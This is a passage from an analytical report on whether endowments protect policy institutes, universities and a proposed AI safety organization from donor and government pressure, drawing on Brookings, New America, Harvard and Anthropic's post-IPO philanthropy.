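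That reply is a better argument for giving such a campaign a secure start than for funding it indefinitely. A campaign's success depends on persuading people, so if it can't persuade any new donors after several years, that is some evidence that its message isn't working. A donor who accepted Reich's argument could endow Northgate's research and leave its campaigners to raise their own money after the first few years.

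## Endowed and donor-funded think tanks compared

Think tanks publish research that other experts can check, and they brief politicians and help draft laws. Some began with a large endowment from one donor and others have always depended on annual gifts, so comparing them is a rough test of how permanent capital affects an organization that wants to influence policy. If an endowment makes researchers independent of funders, endowed institutes should turn down money more often than donor-funded ones.

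### How much endowments pay for

Three Washington institutes publish enough detail to compare. The Brookings Institution works on most areas of public policy, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on foreign affairs, and the Peterson Institute on trade and finance. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the Brookings Institution's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), and a copy of Peterson's tax return on Siviq's *Peter G Peterson Institute for International Economics*.

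| Institute | Year to | Endowment | Paid out for operations | Share of income | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | June 2025 | 466.6 | 23.0 | 22% | 22% |
| Carnegie Endowment | June 2024 | 485.4 (long-term investments) | 17.3 | 23% | 35% |
| Peterson | June 2024 | 63.7 | 2.8 | 19% | 17% |

Carnegie's two percentages differ because a charity records a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it, so Carnegie's 2024 income included money for later years. The share of spending better measures how much an institute depends on its donors.

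By that measure, donors and other outside sources pay for about two-thirds of Carnegie's work and around four-fifths of the work at the other two. The notes to Brookings' accounts call the endowment "the core source of operational funds", and Peterson's tax return has almost the same sentence. But Brookings' notes also describe "the ongoing pursuit of contributions and grants" as the most important part of its business model, which fits the numbers better. Donors added $14.5 million to Peterson's endowment in the five years to June 2024, and the share of its spending that the endowment covers rose from 13 percent to 17 percent.

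The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council, two other large Washington institutes, raise most of their money from current donors, including companies and governments. Endowment income pays for a small part of their work.

The Russell Sage Foundation in New York is funded almost entirely by its endowment. Margaret Olivia Sage set it up in 1907 with $10 million to improve living conditions in the United States, and it now funds and publishes social science. The Carnegie Council, a small New York body that works on ethics in international affairs, looks similar. It held about $50 million in reserves and endowment at the end of 2024, and had received only $262,363 in contributions other than grants over the previous six months.

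Both are far smaller than Brookings and keep to one subject, though the subject can change. Russell Sage spent its early decades on social work and reform, including a campaign for small-loan laws. After the Second World War it turned to academic social science, and it needed no funder's approval to do so.

At a payout rate of 5 percent, the Carnegie Endowment's investments would support about $24 million a year, half of what it spends. It could have stayed that size and been a respectable institute with no need of donors, but it raises money to run centers in Berlin, Beirut, Brussels, India and Singapore. Donors restricted 94 percent of the contributions it recorded in 2024, so most of that money pays for work that a donor has agreed to support. Hansmann argues that an endowment is a reserve for refusing unwelcome money. Carnegie could use its fund that way, but its accounts suggest that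 it mainly uses the fund as a base for growth.

Endowed institutes have understandable reasons to grow. Endowment income covers the salaries and offices that grantmakers prefer not to pay for, which makes an institute more attractive to them. That income can also pay for fundraising. Brookings spent $8.4 million on fundraising in 2025, more than a third of what its endowment supplied.

### Brookings and Qatar

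*Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*, a September 2014 New York Times article, reported that foreign governments and bodies connected with them had given or promised at least $92 million to 28 American research organizations over four years. Norway had agreed to pay the Center for Global Development $5 million, partly to persuade American officials to double spending on a foreign aid program.

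Qatar, the biggest donor to Brookings in the story, had agreed in 2013 to give $14.8 million over four years. The money helped pay for a Brookings center in Doha and a project on American relations with the Islamic world. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow in Doha, told the newspaper that he was told at his job interview he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings replied that funders did not influence its scholars, and pointed to Doha publications that criticized Qatar's education reforms and its support for militants in Syria.

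Those publications are reasonable evidence against the claim that nobody in Doha could criticize the government. They don't show whether people avoided some subjects, and Ali's account concerns the terms of the job, which readers couldn't learn from the finished papers.

The relationship caused Brookings more trouble in June 2022, when its president, the retired general John Allen, resigned while the FBI was investigating whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar before taking the post in 2017. Prosecutors closed the case the next year without charges. By the time he resigned, Brookings had said it no longer took Qatari money.

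Brookings was already one of the richest think tanks in Washington when it accepted Qatar's gift, which at $3.7 million a year would be about 3.5 percent of its income today. It now reviews foreign funders for their democratic status and their record on human rights and independent research, and requires them to accept its rules on research independence. Brookings reports on its website that money from all foreign governments is typically under 5 percent of its funding. It could do without this money by cutting its budget by a twentieth, or by raising its endowment payout rate from 5.1 percent to at most 6.3 percent, which would probably wear the fund down over time. Its endowment is large enough for it to refuse the money, but it has preferred to run the extra programs.

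### Google and New America

The case most like AI safety's situation was at New America, a Washington think tank funded mainly by grants and gifts. Google, its then chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016. New America's Open Markets team, led by former journalist Barry Lynn, studied monopolies.

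On June 27, 2017, the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement praising the decision and urging American regulators to act too. According to the New York Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with the statement. It disappeared from the website for a few hours and then came back. A couple of days later Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave, and by the end of August the split was public.

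Slaughter and Google both denied that Google had asked for this. She said Lynn had repeatedly refused to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality. That may be true, but she was also concerned about money. A year earlier, before a conference on monopolies that Lynn was organizing, she had emailed him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and told him to think about how he was endangering funding for others.

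Her email shows how a donor can have influence without making a demand. When someone offends a donor, others usually lose too, so colleagues and managers have reason to apply the pressure themselves.

An endowment would have made it easier for Slaughter to ignore Schmidt, but it would not have protected Lynn from Slaughter, because the fund would have belonged to New America and a team inside an institute has no claim on the institute's capital. Lynn's team set up on its own as the Open Markets Institute and continued its research. Lina Khan, who had worked there, went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission.

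### The Think Tank Funding Tracker

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a less military foreign policy, began publishing a database of think tank donors in 2025. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains how Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout built it. They took 50 leading think tanks and collected what each had disclosed about three kinds of donor since 2019:

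- foreign governments, including companies they own, plus NATO and the United Nations
- the US federal government
- the 100 largest defense companies, and nine others that they added

Most think tanks report their funding in ranges, such as "$100,000 to $249,999". The researchers added up the bottom of each range, so their totals are minimums. From 2019 to 2023 they found more than $110 million from foreign governments, $34.7 million from defense companies and $1.49 billion from the US government. RAND, which runs research centers for the government, received $1.4 billion of the US government money.

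Each of the 50 think tanks received an openness score of zero to five stars. A think tank earned one star for publishing a donor list, one for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating the list every year. Publishing exact donation amounts earned two more stars, while sorting donors into at least four donation ranges earned one. Nine think tanks scored four or five, 23 scored one to three, and 18 disclosed almost nothing and scored zero.

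The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers 75 foreign policy think tanks. They received over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from defense contractors in 2024, and about 40 percent of them named no donors. In March 2026, the front page of the Think Tank Funding Tracker ranked the Atlantic Council first for foreign government money, with at least $25.3 million since 2019. Brookings ($18.5 million) and the Carnegie Endowment ($13.8 million) also received foreign government money despite their large endowments.

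The rankings use dollar totals, so large institutes place high even when the money is a small part of their budgets. Think tanks that disclose their donors are also at a disadvantage, because those that hide theirs add nothing to the totals. The score measures disclosure, not independence, so the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles is in the top group although all its money comes from one donor's trust.

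The database excludes private foundations, individuals and most technology companies, and these omissions matter more for AI safety. It would not have included Google's funding of New America, and it does not include Google's and OpenAI's gifts to Carnegie.

Quincy openly says that its own cause guided its choice of which donors to track. Quincy also depends on donors. The Quincy Institute's *2024 Financial Statements* (2025) show $5.3 million in grants and contributions and $94,047 in investment returns. In its 2025 brief, Quincy notes that nothing in the data implies causation, and that donors may seek out people who already agree with them. Its 2026 press release is less careful, suggesting that the funding might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran that February. The release then names three supporters of the war that do not publish their donors, so the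 tracker has no data on them.

### Studies of funding and output

The Quincy Institute's evidence that money changes what think tanks publish comes from interviews. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied 45 think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy and interviewed dozens of current and former staff and grant managers. One grant manager told them that recipients know they might not get funded again "if they're very disloyal". Staff described censoring themselves, and in some cases donors had intervened directly.

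This is good evidence that the pressure exists. It is weaker evidence of how much difference the pressure makes, because all 45 think tanks acknowledged money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons. Without a comparison group that had no such funding, the study can't separate the effect of the money from the influence of a profession in which most experts favor nuclear deterrence anyway.

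Documented cases of donor influence range from paid studies to softened statements. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a private study of an arms control agreement that hindered its purchase of armed drones. The Atlantic Council let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran, and the author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument. The Center for American Progress had received over $500,000 a year from the Emirates, a Saudi ally. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it removed a call for consequences from its statement. Quincy's researchers say explicit payment for a report is rare and this last kind of softening is much more common.

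A better statistical test comes from research on nonprofits more broadly. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues matched grants from large American companies' foundations to the comments that nonprofits file when federal agencies propose new rules. Soon after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Because the change followed the grant, this is more convincing than a simple comparison of who funds whom. Still, the company may be paying a nonprofit to say what it already believed, which would change what officials hear but not the nonprofit's views. None of these studies compares organizations by how much of their budget an endowment covers.

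### What a fair test would need

Comparing endowed institutes with unendowed ones would be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. They study different subjects, donors endow organizations they already trust, and most endowed organizations are old. Arms manufacturers have little interest in what the Russell Sage Foundation publishes about American wages, so its freedom from defense money is weak evidence of what an endowment would do for CSIS. The comparison would also miss institutes that ran out of money and closed, and gifts that institutes quietly declined, which annual reports don't list.

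Some institutes without a large endowment to cover their costs also refuse money from certain sources. The Heritage Foundation, which has a broad base of individual donors, told Quincy that it had stopped taking money from the defense industry, but it publishes no list of corporate donors, so outsiders cannot check. RAND will not accept funds from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, but the Pentagon is its largest customer. Both institutes have other income, and an endowment is only one possible source of it.

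A fair test would follow the same scholars as their funding changed. Brookings has $83.3 million in permanent funds for chairs and fellowships. Researchers could collect what a scholar wrote while depending on project grants and after moving to an endowed chair, remove the names, and ask independent experts to rate how well each piece suited the earlier donors. They would need to do the same for scholars who stayed on grants, because people also become bolder with age and reputation, and to look at proposals that scholars dropped.

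Even then, the number of scholars would be small. At a 5 percent annual payout, $83.3 million provides about $4.2 million a year, enough for roughly a dozen senior scholars at Peterson's salaries. A useful study would have to combine many institutes and run for a decade. It would also have to assess whether the freer work was better, because a scholar who offends every donor may simply be wrong, and the weak accountability of endowed boards means the error could go unnoticed.

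### What this means for AI policy work

The Carnegie Endowment already does AI policy work and has an endowment to support it. Its scholars run discussions between American and Chinese AI experts, and its technology program received between $100,000 and $249,999 from OpenAI in the year to June 2024. Google gave between $550,000 and $999,999, split between that program and general corporate membership. Carnegie could have replaced both gifts by raising its endowment's payout rate from 3.9 percent to about 4.1 percent.

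There is no evidence that the companies got anything improper for their money, and Ford, Hewlett and several other foundations supported the same program. But an institute with almost ten years' spending invested still took AI companies' money, so a safety institute with a smaller fund can't assume that an endowment will make it refuse. The Future of Life Institute turns such money down because it has a rule against taking it. An institute can adopt such a rule at no expense on the day its endowment arrives, when the rule is easiest to keep.

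Policy institutes need less capital than laboratories. Salaries and benefits were 70 percent of Brookings' spending in 2025, while a group that trains and tests AI models also has to pay for computing. The senior fellows on Peterson's list of best-paid staff each cost about $320,000 to $435,000, including benefits. At a payout rate of 4.5 percent, a permanent post costing $350,000 a year needs an endowment of $7.8 million. Northgate could endow five for $39 million, less than a fifth of what endowing its whole budget would require. It would make sense to assign those posts to questions where likely donors have most at stake, such as whether AI companies' safety claims are accurate or who should pay when a model causes harm, and to let grants cover the rest.

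The case for full endowment is stronger for laboratory work than for policy work, partly because laboratory questions last longer. Andrew Carnegie started both the peace endowment and a set of scientific laboratories with $10 million each, and later gave the laboratories more. The laboratories' fund has grown to about $986 million and, according to Carnegie Science's *Stewardship of a Legacy*, is still their main source of support. The peace endowment has had to adapt to events. Russia forced it to close its Moscow center in 2022, and it opened one in Berlin the next year. An endowment restricted to a narrow subject would probably outlast that subject sooner if it funded policy posts than if it funded research.

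Endowed policy researchers would still depend on officials and AI companies for access. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its officials' participation in think tank events, which affected donor-funded and endowed institutes alike. AI companies decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models, and a policy analyst who has never seen one is easier to dismiss. Northgate's laboratory staff can do a lot with models that anyone can download, but its policy staff need officials who will talk to them.

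A term like the one that protected the surgery chair at UCLA, which named a second institution to receive the fund, could also protect a team inside a larger institute. The donor could have the fund move if the institute closes the team or removes its leader without an outside panel's agreement. If Open Markets had had such a fund when it split from New America, Slaughter would have had to weigh losing it against losing Google's support, and the money could have moved with the research.

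## Whether endowments protected American universities

The richest American universities have far more permanent capital than any think tank. Harvard's endowment was $53.2 billion in June 2024, more than a hundred times what Brookings holds. If endowments make institutions independent, the effect should be visible at universities like Harvard when other funding falls or someone powerful makes demands. Falling markets tested these universities in 2001 and 2008, and the federal government did in 2025.

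### What universities did when their endowments fell

Economists have offered two main accounts of what a university endowment is for. James Tobin thought trustees should pay out a steady income and treat every generation equally. Fischer Black and Robert Merton treated the endowment as insurance that a university draws on more when its other income falls.

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested both accounts on just over 200 doctoral universities, using NACUBO surveys from 1986 to 2009 and federal data on university staff. They measured each year's investment gain or loss as a share of the university's annual costs, because a 20 percent loss hardly matters to a university whose endowment pays for 1 percent of its budget. They compared universities of the same type in the same state and year, such as Northwestern and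 the University of Chicago, so that a recession or a change in state funding would not distort the result.

Under the usual averaging rules, a loss this year should not affect this year's payout. Universities mostly followed their rules after gains but paid out less than the rules called for after losses. Brown and colleagues could calculate the payout required by the rules for 69 universities. Among these, a loss equal to 10 percent of annual costs pushed the payout rate about half a percentage point below the university's own rule. After such a loss, a university with a $500 million endowment, $500 million in yearly costs and a 5 percent rule would have paid out about $22.5 million instead of $25 million.

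The law does not seem to explain these cuts. Brown and colleagues allowed for the 1972 statute's limit on spending from shrunken funds, and the result hardly changed. Their preferred explanation is that university leaders care about the size of the endowment for its own sake, as Hansmann had suspected. They found the cuts almost entirely at universities whose endowment was within 10 percent of its value when the current president took office. Only about an eighth of their observations fall in that range, so this evidence about presidents' motives is no more than suggestive. The evidence that payouts fell below the level set by the rules is stronger, and Brown and colleagues kept that finding in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2014.

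Universities with large losses also employed fewer people than similar universities without them. A loss equal to 10 percent of annual costs was associated with 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track faculty that year and a further 6.1 percent fewer the next. Support staff fell by 6.5 percent in the first year, while the number of administrators did not detectably change. These effects seem too large to be explained by lower payouts alone, since the university in the example lost $2.5 million of payout, or half a percent of its costs. Universities may have cut jobs because they expected smaller payouts for years, or those with the worst losses may have had other troubles.

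Brown and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that universities drew more from their endowments when government appropriations, grants and contracts fell, which is the most useful result for judging independence. Yale had been similarly reluctant to draw more in the 1970s. But these were mostly ordinary changes in public funding, and a board might behave differently if a government withheld grants to change how the university was run.

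### The federal campaign against Harvard

In 2025 the Trump administration withheld federal funding from several universities, accusing them of tolerating antisemitism during protests over the war in Gaza and of discriminating through their diversity programs. Its main legal basis was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin at institutions that take federal money.

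Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) describes the university's dispute with the federal government. On March 31, 2025, federal agencies put $9 billion in funding under review, which presumably included grants to hospitals affiliated with the university. On April 11 the administration demanded federal oversight of hiring, admissions and student discipline, and changes to Harvard's governance. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused on April 14. The government then froze $2.2 billion in multi-year grants and $60 million in contracts, and that spring it terminated more than 900 research grants.

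The administration also pressed Harvard in ways that did not involve research money. In May 2025 it revoked Harvard's permission to enroll international students, who make up about a quarter of the student body. A judge blocked a later presidential proclamation barring them. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, was still considering that injunction in October 2026, more than ten months after the proclamation had expired. Higher Ed Dive reported that the administration had threatened Harvard's access to federal student aid in a dispute over admissions data, and had sought $500 million to settle its investigations, which Garber dismissed.

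In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a new suit against Harvard over its response to antisemitism. A judge dismissed the suit in August, and the government appealed. In July the government also opened an investigation into financial aid for Chinese students.

Harvard has so far won the dispute over its research funding. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Harvard for rejecting its demands, and ordered the government to restore the funding. On appeal, the government argued that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the United States, could order such payments. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes the three judges as skeptical at the hearing on October 5, 2026, where nearly $2.7 billion was at stake. It also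 reports that Harvard's chapter of the American Association of University Professors, a faculty group, had brought its own suit, which the court merged with Harvard's. A group without an endowment could therefore sue, although unlike Harvard it did not have to keep laboratories open during the case.

### The endowment tax

A tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 raised the cost of having a large endowment. Wealthy private universities had paid a flat 1.4 percent on their net investment income. The new law sets the rate by endowment per student, for private universities with at least 3,000 tuition-paying students:

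| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| Over $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 8% |

The rate applies to all of a university's net investment income, so crossing the $2 million line doubles its tax bill. Harvard, which is well above that line, expects to pay about $300 million a year, starting with the fiscal year that began in July 2026. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026), Harvard will hold its endowment payout flat this year to cover the tax.

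The top rate of the endowment tax is far below the 21 percent in earlier proposals. The tax also applies to universities that had no dispute with the administration, so Harvard could not have avoided it by settling. But it is the one form of federal pressure that grows with the endowment, and a university's wealth cannot protect it from the tax.

### Seven universities compared

The table gives rounded endowments for June 2024, the last annual figures before the freezes. The federal sums are as officials or the press reported them at the time. Some cover several years of grants, so they are not all comparable.

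| University | Endowment ($ billions) | Per student ($ millions) | Federal money at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 53 | 2.2 | Nearly $2.7 billion | Sued and won in September 2025; the government appealed |
| MIT | 25 | 2.1 | No freeze aimed at MIT in particular | Refused a federal "compact" in October 2025 |
| Pennsylvania | 22 | 0.9 | $175 million | Changed its policy on transgender athletes in July 2025; paid nothing |
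| Columbia | 15 | 0.5 | $400 million at first, then more | Agreed in July 2025 to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor |
| Northwestern | 14 | 0.7 | $790 million | Agreed in November 2025 to pay $75 million |
| Cornell | 11 | 0.4 | Over $1 billion, by officials' count | Agreed in November 2025 to pay the government $30 million and invest $30 million in farm research |
| Brown | 7 | 0.7 | $510 million | Agreed in July 2025 to spend $50 million on job training in Rhode Island over ten years |

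In the table, the case for endowments rests on one university, Harvard. Of the six universities that faced a targeted freeze, only Harvard went to court instead of reaching an agreement. The two universities with endowments over $2 million per student made no deal, and the four with the smallest endowments all agreed to spend money, but MIT did not face the same choice as the others. It refused a compact that offered better access to federal funds in return for policy changes. Brown and Pennsylvania refused the compact too, as did the University of Arizona, whose endowment is a small fraction of MIT's.

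The University of Pennsylvania doesn't fit that argument well. It had the second-largest endowment of the six and the least money at risk, less than 1 percent of its endowment, but it still reached an agreement. The changes it accepted were narrow, and its leaders may have thought they were giving up little. The $400 million frozen at Columbia was under 3 percent of its endowment, but Columbia also had to consider future grants. It received about $1.3 billion a year from the federal government, roughly a fifth of its revenue. Harvard's federal research revenue was $687 million in fiscal 2024, about 11 percent of its revenue. The shares differ partly because Harvard's teaching hospitals are separate organizations with their own grants.

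Harvard's other advantages are hard to separate from its money. It could expect the country's best-known lawyers to take its case and its alumni to rally behind it. The April 11 letter also demanded so much control that many presidents would have found it difficult to accept, whatever their endowment. A different Harvard president with the same $53 billion endowment might have settled. Seven universities are too few to show how much of Harvard's refusal was due to its endowment.

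### Why restricted funds do not act as a reserve

Harvard's endowment consists of about 14,765 separate funds, most with a donor's written terms. According to Harvard University's *Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), more than 80 percent of the total is legally restricted. Most of the rest is tied to a particular school or unit, and less than 5 percent can be used for any purpose across the university. The endowment was $56.9 billion in June 2025, so the part available for any purpose was at most about $2.85 billion, or five months of Harvard's spending.

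Donors have reserved about 6 percent of Harvard's endowment for research, which yields perhaps $170 million a year at a 5 percent payout, and Harvard was already spending that. If it had lost all its federal research money, $687 million a year, it could have replaced it by spending down the endowment's fully flexible funds, which would have lasted about four years. But those funds already pay for part of the university's ordinary budget, so each dollar of principal spent would slightly reduce next year's income.

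Harvard paid out $2.5 billion from its endowment in fiscal 2025, which made up 37 percent of its operating revenue. That money was already paying for professors' salaries, scholarships and libraries. An endowment that supports a large share of the budget also makes the budget larger, so losing other income affects more people.

Harvard's results for fiscal 2026 show that a university can run short of general funds while its restricted funds grow. Harvard reported an overall surplus of $100 million, but Blonigen and Lee (2026), in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, report a deficit of $78.7 million in the unrestricted funds that support general operations. Restricted funds, which Harvard can spend only as donors and sponsors direct, had a surplus of about $180 million. In the same year, the endowment gained more than $11 billion and Harvard cut its wage bill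 by $104 million.

The pattern also appears within Harvard. *FAS Unrestricted Reserves Decline Amid Record Fundraising Year* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that unrestricted reserves at the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's largest division, fell from $207 million in fiscal 2023 to $112 million in fiscal 2026, below the division's target of $175 million. Its restricted funds grew by $30 million in fiscal 2026. The division's finance chief told the faculty that the unrestricted reserves had helped support research during the federal cuts.

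The restrictions do not fully explain Harvard's caution, because money is partly interchangeable. Harvard provided over $750 million in financial aid in fiscal 2025. Endowment funds for scholarships and student support, at 19 percent of the total, probably paid out around $475 million. If Harvard had raised the payout from those funds, it could have moved general money from scholarships to laboratories without breaking any donor's terms. Covering all the aid this way would take a payout of about 7 percent, the level above which some states, such as Utah, presume imprudence, but a smaller increase would still have helped.

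Harvard also did not raise its payout much after its best investment year since 2021. A 5 percent payout on its $68 billion endowment would be $3.4 billion, but Harvard is holding to about $2.6 billion. The $800 million difference is larger than its federal research revenue in 2024, though $300 million of it will go to the new tax. Harvard has a reasonable argument for waiting. Its finance chief, Ritu Kalra, told the Harvard Gazette that "markets can take back what they give", and a rule based on past averages always lags behind a boom. Still, the choice fits Brown and colleagues' finding that universities cut payouts quickly after losses but do not raise them quickly after gains.

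### What Harvard's money did buy

Harvard had enough money to wait for a judge's ruling, which came less than five months after the freeze. At the 2024 rate, Harvard would have received less than $300 million in federal research revenue over five months. It set aside $250 million in central contingency funding, and its schools added more. It also issued $1.2 billion in bonds in fiscal 2025, including $750 million in taxable bonds that spring, with the highest credit ratings.

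Donor restrictions matter less to lenders than to a president trying to fill a budget gap, because a fund that must pay for professorships forever still makes the university less likely to default. Restricted money can therefore help a university borrow even when it cannot spend the principal. Harvard had more ready money after the dispute than before it. Its cash and short-term investments outside the endowment rose from $1.8 billion in June 2024 to about $3 billion two years later.

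The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Legal Bill Hits $210 Million as Fights With Trump Administration Continue* (2026) puts Harvard's legal fees at $210 million in fiscal 2026, up from about $20 million in 2022 and 2023. Harvard Magazine attributes $157 million of the 2026 total to defending the university against the administration. That figure appears to be the full bill minus a $53 million settlement over stolen body parts at the medical school, so it probably includes some ordinary legal work. The $157 million is still less than a third of the $500 million the administration had wanted from Harvard, and Harvard did not have to accept federal oversight in return.

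Donors also rewarded Harvard for resisting. Gifts for current use reached a record $684 million in fiscal 2026 (Blonigen, 2026, *Harvard Current-Use Gifts Rise 9 Percent to Record $684 Million*). Harvard's endowment of more than $50 billion had not freed it from its donors either. Two years earlier, major donors had paused or withdrawn gifts over the university's response to antisemitism, and total contributions fell by $151 million.

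Harvard's court victory did not restore its research. Its federal research revenue fell by nearly 20 percent in fiscal 2026, to $506 million, according to *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The drop is about a third if the fiscal 2025 figure includes the $116 million that researchers spent on terminated awards that year, which Harvard left out. Harvard won fewer new awards and spent more slowly on old ones. The university paid for roughly $400 million of its research itself, but total research activity still fell from $1.4 billion to $1.2 billion.

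Harvard's job cuts were only partly due to the federal government. Its expenses were growing faster than its revenue before the freeze, and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which eliminated 165 positions in the summer of 2026, had a structural deficit of $365 million.

### What carries over to a safety organization

Northgate has no students and would probably take little federal money, so most of this pressure would not affect it. The government would have no research grants to freeze and no student visas to revoke. Title VI would apply only if Northgate accepted federal funding, and the university tax would not apply. If Northgate were a private foundation, it would pay a 1.39 percent tax on its investment income. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to double that rate for foundations with between $50 million and $250 million in assets, but the final law did not change it. On $15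 million of investment income, the increase would have cost Northgate about $210,000 a year.

The government would still have some leverage. Northgate might employ foreign researchers who need work visas, and in September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers. Ten such hires would cost a tenth of Northgate's budget. Northgate would also depend on its tax exemption. Trump said in 2025 that the government would take away Harvard's exemption, though federal law forbids a president from ordering the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer. Losing the exemption would matter less to an organization that already had its endowment than to one still seeking deductible gifts, but the endowed organization's investment gains would become taxable.

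Legal costs would hurt Northgate more than they hurt Harvard. Harvard's $157 million was about 2.4 percent of its spending. The same share of Northgate's budget is $240,000, but a long case against a federal agency could easily cost it $2 million a year, a fifth of its budget. If its donor had restricted the endowment to technical alignment research, Northgate might not be able to use it to pay lawyers defending its policy work.

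Relative to its spending, a small organization can match Harvard's unrestricted funds more easily than the totals suggest. Harvard's fully unrestricted endowment covers about five months of its spending, and Northgate could cover five months of its own with a little over $4 million. An unrestricted gift of $200 million would give Northgate twenty years of spending for any charitable purpose, far more than any university in the table has. A donor who wants Northgate to be able to resist pressure should therefore care more about leaving the money unrestricted than about making the fund as large as possible.

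Northgate's board would also have to be willing to spend its quasi-endowment, and the 2014 study gives reason to doubt that boards are. The board could write an exception into the spending policy in advance. With a $67 million fund that normally pays $3 million a year, the policy could allow $7 million a year for two years if a major funder left over something Northgate had published. The extra $4 million a year would fully replace a funder of that size while Northgate looked for others. Over two years, the extra spending would total $8 million, about 12 percent of the fund.

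## Safety organizations funded by AI-company shares

Much of the money that could endow an organization like Northgate is now in shares of the companies it would study. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At a 5 percent payout, that would fund $5.6 billion of grants a year, about three times what all funders together are projected to give to AI safety in 2026. Most of it will presumably go to other causes, but even a tenth would put the founders among the field's largest funders.

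### What the founders and staff have promised

The pledge has circulated in two versions. Pollard describes it as 80 percent of the founders' equity, while Fortune (2026) reported it in June as 80 percent of their wealth. The second version clearly covers money from shares a founder has already sold, and the first may not. Neither version names a recipient. Courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money relying on it, but no charity could sue over a promise to give to good causes in general.

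The founders could not quickly turn the pledged shares into cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the public offering at about $81 billion and a private sale alongside it at $26 billion, so the founders have pledged about as much stock as investors bought in the two sales combined. Any foundations they set up will probably hold Anthropic shares for years. The pledge's value also changes daily. The shares sold at $83 and closed the next day at $88.91, which raised the value of the pledge by about $8 billion.

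Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a lot. The company matches their gifts of equity with Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters, and works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. US tax law encourages donors to give shares directly, because they can deduct the shares' full market value and never pay tax on the gain. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* reports that several members of Congress object to the lost revenue, which gives donors a reason to act before any rule change.

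Forecasts of the total are large and uncertain. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving put it at about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

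Some charities are already spending in anticipation of donations funded by AI-company shares. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a mobile phone supply chain to reach many more people. A safety organization that hired on the same expectation would have a payroll that depended on AI share prices before it had received any donations.

### Who controls the Public Benefit Fund

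Anthropic also plans to commit 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), stockholders must approve the commitment, and the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company's value rose 50 percent to $2.25 trillion, the Fund could hold 7 percent, or $157.5 billion, more than double the initial $75 billion.

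The Fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Nobody outside the company receives a gift until the Fund pays them. A charity must permanently use its assets for charitable purposes, and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't. But the sole owner of an LLC can ordinarily rewrite its rules or dissolve it, so the commitment is only as firm as whatever separate terms bind Anthropic to it.

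Anthropic's board therefore controls the Fund by default. In late October, the company had not yet decided on the Fund's governance or recipients, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). It could give these decisions to a separate committee, but the board would normally choose that committee too.

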